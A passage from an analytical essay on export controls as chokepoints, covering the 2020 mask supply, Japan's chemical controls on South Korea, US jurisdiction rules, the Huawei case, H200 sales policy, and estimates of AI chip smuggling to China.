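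Stockpiles delay the harm. If the target holds enough of a component for $m$ months of normal use and loses a share $s$ of its supply, the stock only has to fill the gap, so it lasts $m/s$ months. A six-month stock lasts a little over six months if the target loses 95% of supply, but more than 13 if it loses 45%. The target avoids the harm if it can find a substitute before the stock runs out. Services can't be stockpiled, so a chip designer can store finished chips but not a foundry's future factory time.

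The elasticity also depends on how much time buyers have. A factory that can't change its supplier this month may manage it in three years, after testing another company's material and adjusting its process. Most estimates come from ordinary price changes, which give buyers little reason to go to this trouble. A cut-off gives them a much stronger reason, and their government may pay for the work. The usual estimates therefore probably understate how easily buyers can switch over several years and overstate how easily they can switch in the first few weeks.

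### Companies, coalitions and shortages

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the standard measure of market concentration, adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Economists mostly use it to study companies' market power, but Maggiori points out that Albert Hirschman devised it in a 1945 book about power between states.

The formulas should use the coalition's combined market share, because concentration among companies can differ a great deal from concentration within a coalition. If ten companies in allied countries each have 9% of a market and one outsider has 10%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 910, which looks competitive, but the allies together control 90%. If one company in the coalition and one in the target country each have half the market, the index is 5,000, yet the target's company could make up for a cut-off by doubling its output.

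The coalition can withhold that full share only if every member stops selling. If two of the ten allied companies keep selling, the share falls from 90% to 72%, and the suppliers still selling would need to grow by 257% rather than 900% to make up the loss. Adding members has the opposite effect. Clayton and colleagues expect that the American coalition's power would rise considerably if Singapore, a large financial centre outside it, joined.

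Having few suppliers still matters, mainly because it often means the product is hard to make. It also means a government has fewer sellers to direct.

A shortage is different from a cut-off. In a shortage, buyers together want more than all the suppliers can make, so every buyer may go short without anyone having the power to exclude a particular one. Prices and shipments help to tell the two apart. Prices rise for all buyers in a shortage and goods go to whoever pays, whereas in a cut-off, shipments to one buyer collapse while others still get theirs.

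However, a shortage can make a cut-off more powerful. Outside suppliers have nothing to spare for the target, and the coalition's companies lose few sales because other customers are waiting.

### Medical masks in 2020

At the start of the pandemic, China supplied three-quarters of US mask imports, and domestic producers met less than 10% of American demand, according to Fishman. China's position looked strong. If it had stopped selling, other exporters would have had to quadruple their sales to the United States just to keep imports at their old level.

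But demand rose when COVID-19 broke out. According to the OECD's 2020 report *The face mask global value chain in the COVID-19 outbreak*, China made about half the world's masks and could produce 20 million a day in January. It would have needed 240 million a day to equip its own health, manufacturing and transport workers. China was also importing masks, and all orders in January and February went to its government.

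The trade figures mostly point to a shortage. Bown (2022) found in *How COVID-19 Medical Supply Shortages Led to Extraordinary Trade and Industrial Policy* that China exported 12.5% fewer masks and respirators in the first quarter of 2020 than a year earlier. In April it exported nearly twice as many as before the pandemic, but the average price was still more than eight times as high.

Bown found that China's exports to the United States followed much the same path as its exports to Europe and the rest of the world, although American officials worried that China was holding back supplies for political reasons. Bown warns that trade data alone can't separate the effects of government policy from those of the outbreak and the factory closures. Exports fell too little in the first quarter, and too similarly across destinations, to show that China was singling out any country.

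The United States could even direct some of the Chinese supply. In April 2020 the US government used emergency powers to tell 3M, an American company, to import 166.5 million respirators from its Chinese plants over three months. 3M reported in July that it had done so.

How quickly substitutes appeared depended on the product. American production of N95s, tight-fitting respirators that filter finer particles than surgical masks, rose fourfold, but this may slightly overstate how easily the United States escaped its dependence. USITC, the US trade commission, found that American companies supplied a large share of the country's N95s before the pandemic, but a radio report carried by GPB, a public broadcaster, put the American-made share below 10%. If the commission is right, these manufacturers were expanding an already substantial industry, which is much easier than replacing a supplier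 with three-quarters of the market.

A rule change also gave hospitals a substitute without requiring new factories. Before the pandemic, over 95% of American N95 use was industrial, for example to protect workers from dust. In March 2020 the Food and Drug Administration let hospitals use respirators that had only industrial approval. Manufacturers then added capacity quickly. Honeywell increased its capacity 50-fold, to a billion N95s a year, according to ABC17 News.

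Many textile companies could sew or weld masks, but the filter material was harder to get. The filter layer needs melt-blown polypropylene, a fabric of very fine, electrically charged plastic fibres. The OECD found that few companies made it, because the machinery was so expensive, and that most potential new mask makers were waiting for fabric. A buyer looking only at finished masks would have missed the stage where supply was tightest.

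The problem was worse for hospital gloves. Before the pandemic, the United States made about 500 million nitrile gloves a year. During it, the country used 1.8 billion a week, so domestic output would have had to rise nearly 190-fold to meet demand. Bown reports that John Polowczyk, who ran the government's supply effort, said it was impossible to surge production from zero.

Some of the new mask makers did not last long, or feared they wouldn't. By May 2021 mask prices had fallen so far that an association of 26 small American producers asked President Biden for help. They accused China of selling below cost and said that 54% of their production would shut within 60 days if this continued. A country can find substitutes during a crisis and still return to its old supplier afterwards.

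### Japan's controls on chip chemicals for South Korea

Japan's 2019 controls on South Korea are a better test for chips, because one government singled out a buyer. The controls required a separate licence for each shipment of photoresist (the light-sensitive coating used in lithography), hydrogen fluoride (used to etch and clean wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a plastic).

*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) gives, for each chemical, Japan's share of South Korean imports before the dispute and an elasticity of substitution. The table below applies the two formulas to these figures to show the effect a complete cut-off would have had, and adds Kim's figures for what South Korea then bought from Japan.

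| | Photoresist | Fluorinated polyimide | Hydrogen fluoride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's share of Korean imports | 94% | 45% | 43% |
| Elasticity | 2.16 | 3.61 | 5.12 |
| Growth required of other suppliers | About 1,500% | 81% | 75% |
| Price multiple | 11 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| Imports from Japan in July 2019 (earlier average = 100) | 192 | 109 | 17 |
| Average to the end of 2020 | 110 | 83 | 12 |

South Korean companies behaved roughly as the formulas predict. They stockpiled photoresist, which would have been extremely hard to replace, and switched away from Japanese hydrogen fluoride almost at once. They did some of both with polyimide. Kim finds that the model's results depend heavily on Japan's initial share and change little when all three chemicals are given the same elasticity. This is reassuring because the elasticities come from trade data for 1990 to 2001 and cover product categories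 that only roughly match the chemicals.

*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) estimates that export controls reduced Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019. Those exports were still low in 2021. To make the estimate, Makioka and Zhang compared the restricted trade with Japan's exports of similar products and its exports to other countries.

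South Korea bought more from Taiwan and the United States instead. In another version of the paper, Makioka and Zhang report that Japan meanwhile sold more hydrogen fluoride to the United States. Switching customers in this way weakens a cut-off. Makioka and Zhang also found that South Korean companies produced more at home.

China's contribution is less clear. Kim finds that the value of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports from China fell by about 35%, while Makioka and Zhang, who use a broader product category, find that imports from China rose. The choice of category also changes Japan's starting share, which is 43% in Kim's data and 32% in theirs. Both are far below the 70% of world chip-grade supply that Beaumier and Cartwright cite. To replace Japan entirely, other suppliers would have had to increase their supply by 47% if Japan's share was 32%, and by 233% if it was 70%. Trade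 statistics don't separate out the very pure grades that chipmakers need, so the lower figures probably make Japan look easier to replace than it was.

The same problem is more serious for photoresist. Makioka and Zhang note that the controls covered mainly photoresist for EUV lithography, which was less than 1% of the trade category by quantity. EUV photoresist costs roughly $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan averaged about $150 a kilogram in 2018. A cut-off of the controlled type would barely have reduced the total weight of photoresist imports.

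South Korea found a Belgian source for this chemical. In the third quarter of 2019, the value of its photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold. Most of the increase came from higher prices per kilogram, which suggests that Belgium had started to send the expensive kind. Samsung bought enough in Belgium to last six to ten months. Makioka and Zhang count the switch to Belgium as a successful substitution. Kim disagrees, because the Belgian supplier belonged to JSR, a Japanese company, and Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time.

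Kim's reading seems better for judging whether South Korea had become less dependent on Japanese companies. But the Belgian supply was good enough for Samsung's immediate needs.

According to Kim, Japan never banned any shipments. The threat, the extra paperwork and the uncertainty were enough to change what South Korean companies bought. Japan relaxed the photoresist rules in December 2019 and lifted all the controls in June 2023, after the two countries' leaders met. The controls' failure is good evidence that hydrogen fluoride was not a chokepoint, since South Korea lost most of its Japanese supply and managed without it. It is much weaker evidence about photoresist, because Japan never refused to sell it and kept its share, about 94%, of the imports that did not come through Belgium.

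## Jurisdiction: who can order a cut-off

Japan could restrict exports of chip chemicals in 2019 because the companies that made them were Japanese. The United States has a harder task with AI chips, since TSMC, ASML, SK Hynix and Samsung are all foreign.

A government has jurisdiction over a supply stage if it can order the suppliers there not to sell and they will obey. Governments have this power over companies at home, so Washington can forbid Nvidia to ship a chip. A company in an allied country normally takes orders from its own government, so Washington needs that government to agree to restrict sales, as the Netherlands and Japan have done for some chipmaking tools. The United States also claims authority over foreign goods that contain American parts or result from American technology, and on that basis it can give orders to a foreign company without its government's agreement.

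### American parts: the de minimis rule

US export rules cover a foreign product if controlled American parts or software make up enough of its value:

$$\text{US share}=\frac{\text{value of controlled US content}}{\text{total value of the foreign product}}$$

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets the thresholds, known as de minimis levels. For most destinations, including China, a foreign-made product is outside the rules if controlled US content makes up 25% or less of its value. For a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and Cuba, the limit is 10%.

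Suppose a European company makes a $100 million machine with $30 million of controlled American parts. The US share is 30%, so US rules cover a sale to China. If the company replaces $5 million of those parts with European ones, the share falls to 25% and this rule no longer applies.

BIS has removed the threshold for some products. Subject to certain exemptions, some chipmaking machines bound for China fall under US rules if they contain even one American chip of a listed type. The threshold is also zero for another class of equipment used to make advanced chips, but the ordinary threshold applies if the exporting country has put that equipment on its own control list.

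### American technology: the foreign direct product rule

The de minimis calculation misses most of what the United States contributes to a foreign chip. A processor from TSMC may contain no American parts at all, even though TSMC used American machines at many steps. The foreign direct product rule fills this gap because it depends on how a company made the product. It has several versions for different products, countries and customers, but they work in roughly the same way:

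1. BIS lists the American technology and software that count, by classification code.
2. The foreign product must result from something on the list. This can happen directly, as when an engineer designs a chip with listed American software. It can also happen through the factory, if at least one machine essential to making the product is itself the result of listed American technology. Testing machines count, and so do machines built outside the United States.
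3. The product must be going to a country or customer that the version covers. Where the version depends on the customer, it applies only if the seller knows that the customer is involved.
4. If the product meets these tests, it comes under US export rules. The seller then has to check whether the sale needs a licence, because many covered sales do not.

The version for advanced AI chips applies regardless of destination. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope when it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

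### Huawei and TSMC in 2020

Huawei's addition to the Entity List in May 2019 did not stop TSMC from supplying the company, because the listing covered only goods that already came under US rules. A year later Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, complained that Huawei was getting round the listing by developing its own products, though it still depended on American technology to do so (Alston & Bird, *Commerce Imposes New Export Control Restrictions*, 2020).

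BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in two steps. The first, dated 15 May 2020, covered chips that a foreign foundry made to Huawei's designs using essential equipment derived from American technology (Federal Register, 2020). According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Expands Export Restrictions on Huawei, Extends Temporary General License* (2020), one piece of such equipment in the factory was enough to trigger the rule, and suppliers applying for a licence could expect a refusal.

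Under the May version, Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. BIS amended the rule again in August and added more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, as Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security 2020* records. The rule now applies to a chip from such a factory, whoever designed it, if Huawei is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user.

TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei before the August change. The May rule let foundries deliver chips already in production until 14 September. In TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), held in July, the company said it had accepted no new Huawei orders since 15 May and did not plan to ship Huawei anything after the deadline. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, after Apple. It had ordered 15 million 5-nanometre chips and received 8.8 million, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei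 in a bind*.

The call also helps to explain why TSMC obeyed. When an analyst asked whether TSMC could build an advanced factory without American technology in the next five or ten years, C. C. Wei, the chief executive, said this would be "extremely difficult" and that TSMC was not trying. Losing Huawei was much less of a problem, because TSMC was filling the free capacity with orders from other customers and still expected its revenue to grow by more than 20% that year. The rule would have been much harder to enforce if TSMC had been short of orders, or if good Japanese and European replacements for its American machines had existed.

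### Allies can still refuse

The foreign direct product rule did not require an order from Taiwan's government to work, but it does not fully replace allied consent, because an ally can still resist. It can tell its companies not to comply, decline to help with enforcement, or spend months negotiating over controls of its own while its companies keep selling. Its companies can also remove American parts and machines until the rule no longer applies to them.

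Removing American technology is easy in some cases and almost impossible in others. The European machine maker in the example above had to replace only a sixth of its American parts, while TSMC would have had to replace every essential machine based on American technology. But each use of the rule gives foreign companies a reason to start looking for replacements, so Washington may weaken its long-term jurisdiction by using the rule often.

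In 2026, the Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment for China. US senators from both parties introduced it in April. Allies would have 150 days to comply, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their equipment, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*.

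The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". His foreign minister said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions, and the EU's trade commissioner raised serious concerns. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports all three reactions. The quarrel between Western allies is real, though Chinese state media have an obvious interest in publicising it. Another state outlet's report, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), cites Reuters for Jetten's plan to raise the matter at the G20 summit in Miami.

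Money is a large part of the disagreement, because a decision by Congress could cost a Dutch company up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Faisal puts China at roughly 20% of ASML's expected 2026 revenue. ASML's actual loss could be smaller, because other chipmakers might buy the machines that China could not. But the bill would also stop ASML from repairing and updating machines already in Chinese factories, and no other customer could replace that work. South Korea could face a similar choice over memory.

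An ally's refusal does not always prevent a cut-off. In 2018 SWIFT dropped key Iranian banks under American threats even though the EU objected. Still, both the zero-threshold rule and the MATCH Act let allies avoid direct American control by adopting controls themselves, which suggests that US officials and legislators value allies' consent. That consent matters because one ally that keeps selling can badly weaken a cut-off.

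### Who decides in Washington

Farrell and Newman's theory also requires domestic institutions that are able and willing to use a hub. The Huawei case suggests that the United States has the ability. Four months after BIS wrote a rule, the world's leading foundry had stopped supplying one of its biggest customers. BIS had the same powers in 2025 and 2026, but American policy on selling AI chips to China changed direction several times.

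The first reversal concerned the H20, a processor that Nvidia designed to fit within US export limits. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 exports to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave one rationale for such sales when he talked of getting China "addicted" to American chips.

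President Trump made the decision on the more powerful H200 himself. It followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The government collected its 25% as a tariff, so Nvidia had to bring the chips from Taiwan into the United States before sending them to China.

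By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Defense Department has linked to the Chinese military. These figures come from a House committee report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). BIS said applicants had to meet significant extra security requirements to get case-by-case review. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

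Other departments disagreed with Commerce, most clearly over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping China obtain advanced Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) calls his remarks an unusually public rebuke and reports Megaspeed's statement that it takes its export-control obligations extremely seriously.

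Bessent was speaking the day after Huang resigned amid revelations about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and senior White House officials were reportedly discussing whether to push Lutnick out (Mollman 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*). Bessent therefore had a reason to blame Commerce, but later events fit his account. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that BIS listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed that month's rule on remote access to chips, although BIS issued it.

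Even Bessent's description of the policy was hard to reconcile with the policy itself. On 13 November he said Trump had made it very clear that China should not get any Nvidia chip above the H100, but Trump had approved the H200, the H100's successor, eleven months earlier. A week after the remark, Bessent said the proper restrictions were in place.

Because one department writes the rules, BIS could issue the Huawei rule without waiting for Congress or for every other agency to agree. But that department can also hold up a restriction that four others want. Judging whether a state is able and willing to use a chokepoint therefore requires knowing who in its government can start or stop a cut-off.

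### Withholding chips or selling them

Those who want to withhold chips argue that computing power is one of the clearest American advantages in AI and that selling it helps a rival catch up. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls believe this advantage could soon matter much more. They expect AI systems to do more of the work of building better AI systems, and they think the leader might gain a lasting advantage. Some of them also want American companies to slow down for safety reasons, but consider this acceptable only if China slows down too.

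Huang and his allies see AI building AI as another step in normal development. They argue that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner, while sales bring in revenue and keep Chinese companies dependent on American ones. In April 2026, Huang said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

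Wessner (2026) takes an intermediate view in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

Rhodium Group estimated how each policy would affect the American lead in computing power. The figures below are the ratio of US computing power to what Chinese companies could use, including what they rent abroad. In the first scenario, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers. In the second, Washington enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

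| Policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals and rented access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tight controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Tight controls give a larger lead in every column, but they help far more if Chinese production grows slowly. The claim that controls speed up Chinese production is therefore very important. If it is completely right, tight controls lead to fast growth and deals lead to slow growth. The American lead in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, and tight controls still give the larger lead in 2027. On these estimates, faster Chinese production could cancel the benefit of controls by 2030 but would not make them worse than selling.

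That comparison leaves out part of the case for sales. It does not count the revenue, and it stops in 2030, so it excludes how much less a China with its own strong chip industry would have to fear from a later American threat.

But sales can make China dependent only if it accepts the chips, and so far its government has mostly refused. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing began to let some in during the summer, case by case. Buyers had to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and several large internet companies had received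 only about 10,000 each.

Chinese companies wanted more chips than that, but Beijing held them back to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. This suggests that Beijing takes the danger of a later cut-off seriously. Its caution supports the idea that dependence would give Washington leverage, but also makes that dependence much harder to create.

The American reversals have probably made it harder still. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why or saying whether it would start again. A Chinese company deciding between Nvidia's chips and slower domestic ones has to consider whether it can buy the next batch, and since April 2025 the answer has changed several times.

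## Observability: who can tell whether a cut-off holds

A government that can order every supplier to stop selling still has to find out whether the target is getting the product anyway. Observability is how well the controlling state can tell who has the controlled item and whether people are obeying its order.

An official who checks that SWIFT has disconnected an Iranian bank is relying on observability. This differs from Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, which the US Treasury used when it searched SWIFT's records to learn about others.

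SWIFT makes it easy both to gather information about its users and to tell whether a cut-off holds, but a supply stage may allow only one of these. A toolmaker may know exactly which factory has each of its machines, and therefore whether anyone has broken an export ban, while learning little about the chips the factory makes. By contrast, American agencies learned a great deal about foreigners from internet traffic, but if Washington had told American companies to stop serving one country, people there could have connected through another, and the companies might not have noticed.

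### What makes an item observable

Six features make it easier to follow an item after its sale.

| Feature | Why it helps | Finished AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Few units | Inspectors can check every one | No, large buyers order tens of thousands |
| Large size | The item is hard to move or hide | No, one person can carry a module |
| Individual identity | An inspector can match an item to its sale | Partly, since a serial number helps only someone who can get to the chip |
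| Fixed installation | The item stays where the seller delivered it | No, servers slide out of their racks |
| Need for the maker's service | The maker keeps hearing from whoever has it | Weak, since chips can run for years without a visit |
| Few buyers | The seller can get to know each one | Partly, since a few giants buy most chips but many smaller firms buy and resell the rest |

One feature can make up for the lack of another. Cars are numerous and mobile, but governments can keep track of them because each has a number plate and, in many countries, needs regular inspection. For export controls, the need for service is probably the most useful feature, because the seller keeps getting new information for as long as the buyer uses the item. A sales record only shows where the item went first.

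Sastry and colleagues drew up a similar list in 2024 to explain why governments might regulate AI through computing power: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains the terms. Training a large model takes so much equipment and electricity that others can detect it. Export controls and licences can exclude people from advanced chips. Regulators can quantify computing power because chips perform a countable number of operations.

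These properties overlap only partly with observability. Concentrated supply means having few suppliers, and excludability depends mostly on jurisdiction and the lack of substitutes. Detectability is closer, but it applies to large data centres, not individual chips. According to Ansari, infrared imaging can find an undeclared data centre by its heat, but power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation. Power use also doesn't show who owns or rents the servers. So even when computing power has all four properties, a government may not know whether its rival is using it.

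Ansari finds that the US chip controls rely on abilities they do not themselves provide: checking who is using a chip after its sale, spotting diversion through third countries and preventing equivalent access through the cloud.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, judges that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them. Ownership is also concentrated. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, although a rival doesn't need most of the world's chips.

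### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median was about 3% of the world's AI computing power but about a third of China's. Sellers could therefore have delivered 97% of their chips to the right customers while the cut-off still failed to stop a large part of China's supply.

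Epoch AI made two separate estimates and combined them. One starts from indictments and press investigations into chips that left legitimate supply chains. Some allegations may be false, some of the chips may never have reached China, and nobody has detected all the smuggling. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$\text{total}=\frac{\text{alleged chips}\times\text{share that really reached China}}{\text{share of all smuggling detected}}$$

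The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming half of these reached China, the total smuggled there is about 1.4 million if investigators detect 10% of smuggling, 560,000 if they detect 25%, and 176,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI's full simulation, which varies all the inputs, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate affects the estimate most, and it is largely a guess. Epoch AI's median of 25% draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

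The other estimate is based on sellers inside China, where selling controlled chips is legal and they can look for customers fairly openly. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by how much each was likely to sell, then added an allowance for chips that don't go through these sellers. This gave a median of 700,000.

The agreement between the two is somewhat reassuring, but both probably include some of the same chips. Two of the alleged cases, Megaspeed and a case against employees of the server maker Supermicro, also make up almost nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing.

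Other estimates use different evidence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, drew on press reports and a search that found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate into 2025. Juniewicz also compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips explicitly named in procurement and trade documents.

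| Estimate | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Juniewicz | 2024–2025 | China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports |
| C4ADS | 2023 to January 2026 | About $15 million of chips |

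The top three rows are not independent, since ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. The customs comparison also comes from Epoch AI, but it uses separate data, so it is a better check. At the prices in Epoch AI's two largest cases, the $3.2 billion gap would amount to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which is plausible for one route if the total was 660,000. However, customs records can disagree for innocent reasons. For example, an importing country may record where goods originated, while the exporting country records where they went first.

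C4ADS's total is tiny by comparison, and C4ADS considers it almost certainly too low. The difference shows how little of the trade is identified as such in public documents.

More recently, the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That figure is hard to compare with a count of chips, because newer chips do more work per watt.

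Much of the evidence also arrives late. Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. This helps prosecutors, but by then the chips may have been running in China for a year. One-off inspections are also limited, because they show only where the chips are on the day of the visit. One $120 million order on Epoch AI's list was large enough that Nvidia staff visited to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly.

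### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case shows how much the US government depends on others for information. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) set out the official chronology in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

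BIS put Megaspeed and the six other companies on the Entity List hours after Nvidia's board brought Jensen Huang back as chief executive. Sending them anything covered by US export rules now requires a licence, and applications face a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

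The suspicion that chips are missing comes mostly from the press. Epoch AI quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or somewhere Nvidia did not look. More than a third of the chips were therefore unaccounted for, even though Nvidia had designed them and had access to Megaspeed's buildings.

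The listing came seventeen months after the inspection, and poor observability explains only part of the delay. Other departments had wanted the listing for months. Rhodium Group also cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The two departments, which said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, do not mention a pause.

### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

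Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 excludes rented chips.

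US export controls generally allowed this kind of rental. In 2009 BIS advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Even a perfect register of every chip's location would therefore not have revealed these rentals, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

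The rule of 19 November 2026 partly closes this gap. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP}=\text{trillions of operations per second}\times\text{bits per operation}$$

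An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of the number of processors Megaspeed imported.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts data centres that share work as a single system. The rule also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive, even if that operator had no part in the original export. Operators that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or risk future restrictions.

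But the rule depends on what the supplier knows. An exporter that honestly believes a data centre has no Chinese customers does not need this licence, so someone has to find out who the customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs identity checks like those banks carry out, both to enforce the existing rules and to learn how companies get round them. BIS had already moved in this direction with the H200. According to the Federal Register (2026), buyers in China must screen out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States.

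Rented chips could be easier to observe than sold ones. Ansari notes that cloud providers already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. A cloud provider is rather like SWIFT, in that it learns about its customers and can cut them off at any time. The comparison holds only if the provider cooperates and knows who the customer really is.

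The same rule requires a licence to ship chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and tightens checks on foundries' customers. BIS cites the risk of diversion as its reason for the licence requirement. Such a requirement is useful partly because the seller must tell BIS who wants the chips before shipping them. Exporters must report even the sales to US-headquartered buyers that the rule exempts from licensing.

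The United States had previously relied more on host governments. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported. The new licences reduce this dependence because BIS can refuse a sale on its own, but it still needs local officials to help it inspect a building in Johor.

Even those who favour selling chips to China need this kind of oversight, because Washington can hardly bargain with access that Chinese companies already have. Rhodium Group considers action against smuggling and unregulated rental a precondition for a coherent policy, whether that policy allows sales or restricts them.

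### A monopolist that cannot tell its customers apart

Suppose one company makes the world's entire supply of a component, 100 units a month, and nobody can make a substitute. A rival country uses 10 of those units. The company's government orders it to stop supplying the rival. The company wants to obey but cannot tell which customers are buying for the rival.

It can carry on selling to everyone, in which case the rival loses nothing. It can stop selling altogether, and then everyone else loses 90 units so that the rival loses 10. If it cuts every order in half, the rival loses 5 units and everyone else loses 45. When the target's share of sales is $t$, denying it one unit costs other customers

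$$\frac{1-t}{t}$$

units. At a share of 10%, that is 9 units. At 3%, Epoch AI's median for the share of the world's AI computing power that smugglers moved to China, it is 32. The company has a perfect monopoly and its government has full legal authority over it, but they have almost no leverage over this particular rival, because they would hurt their own side far more.

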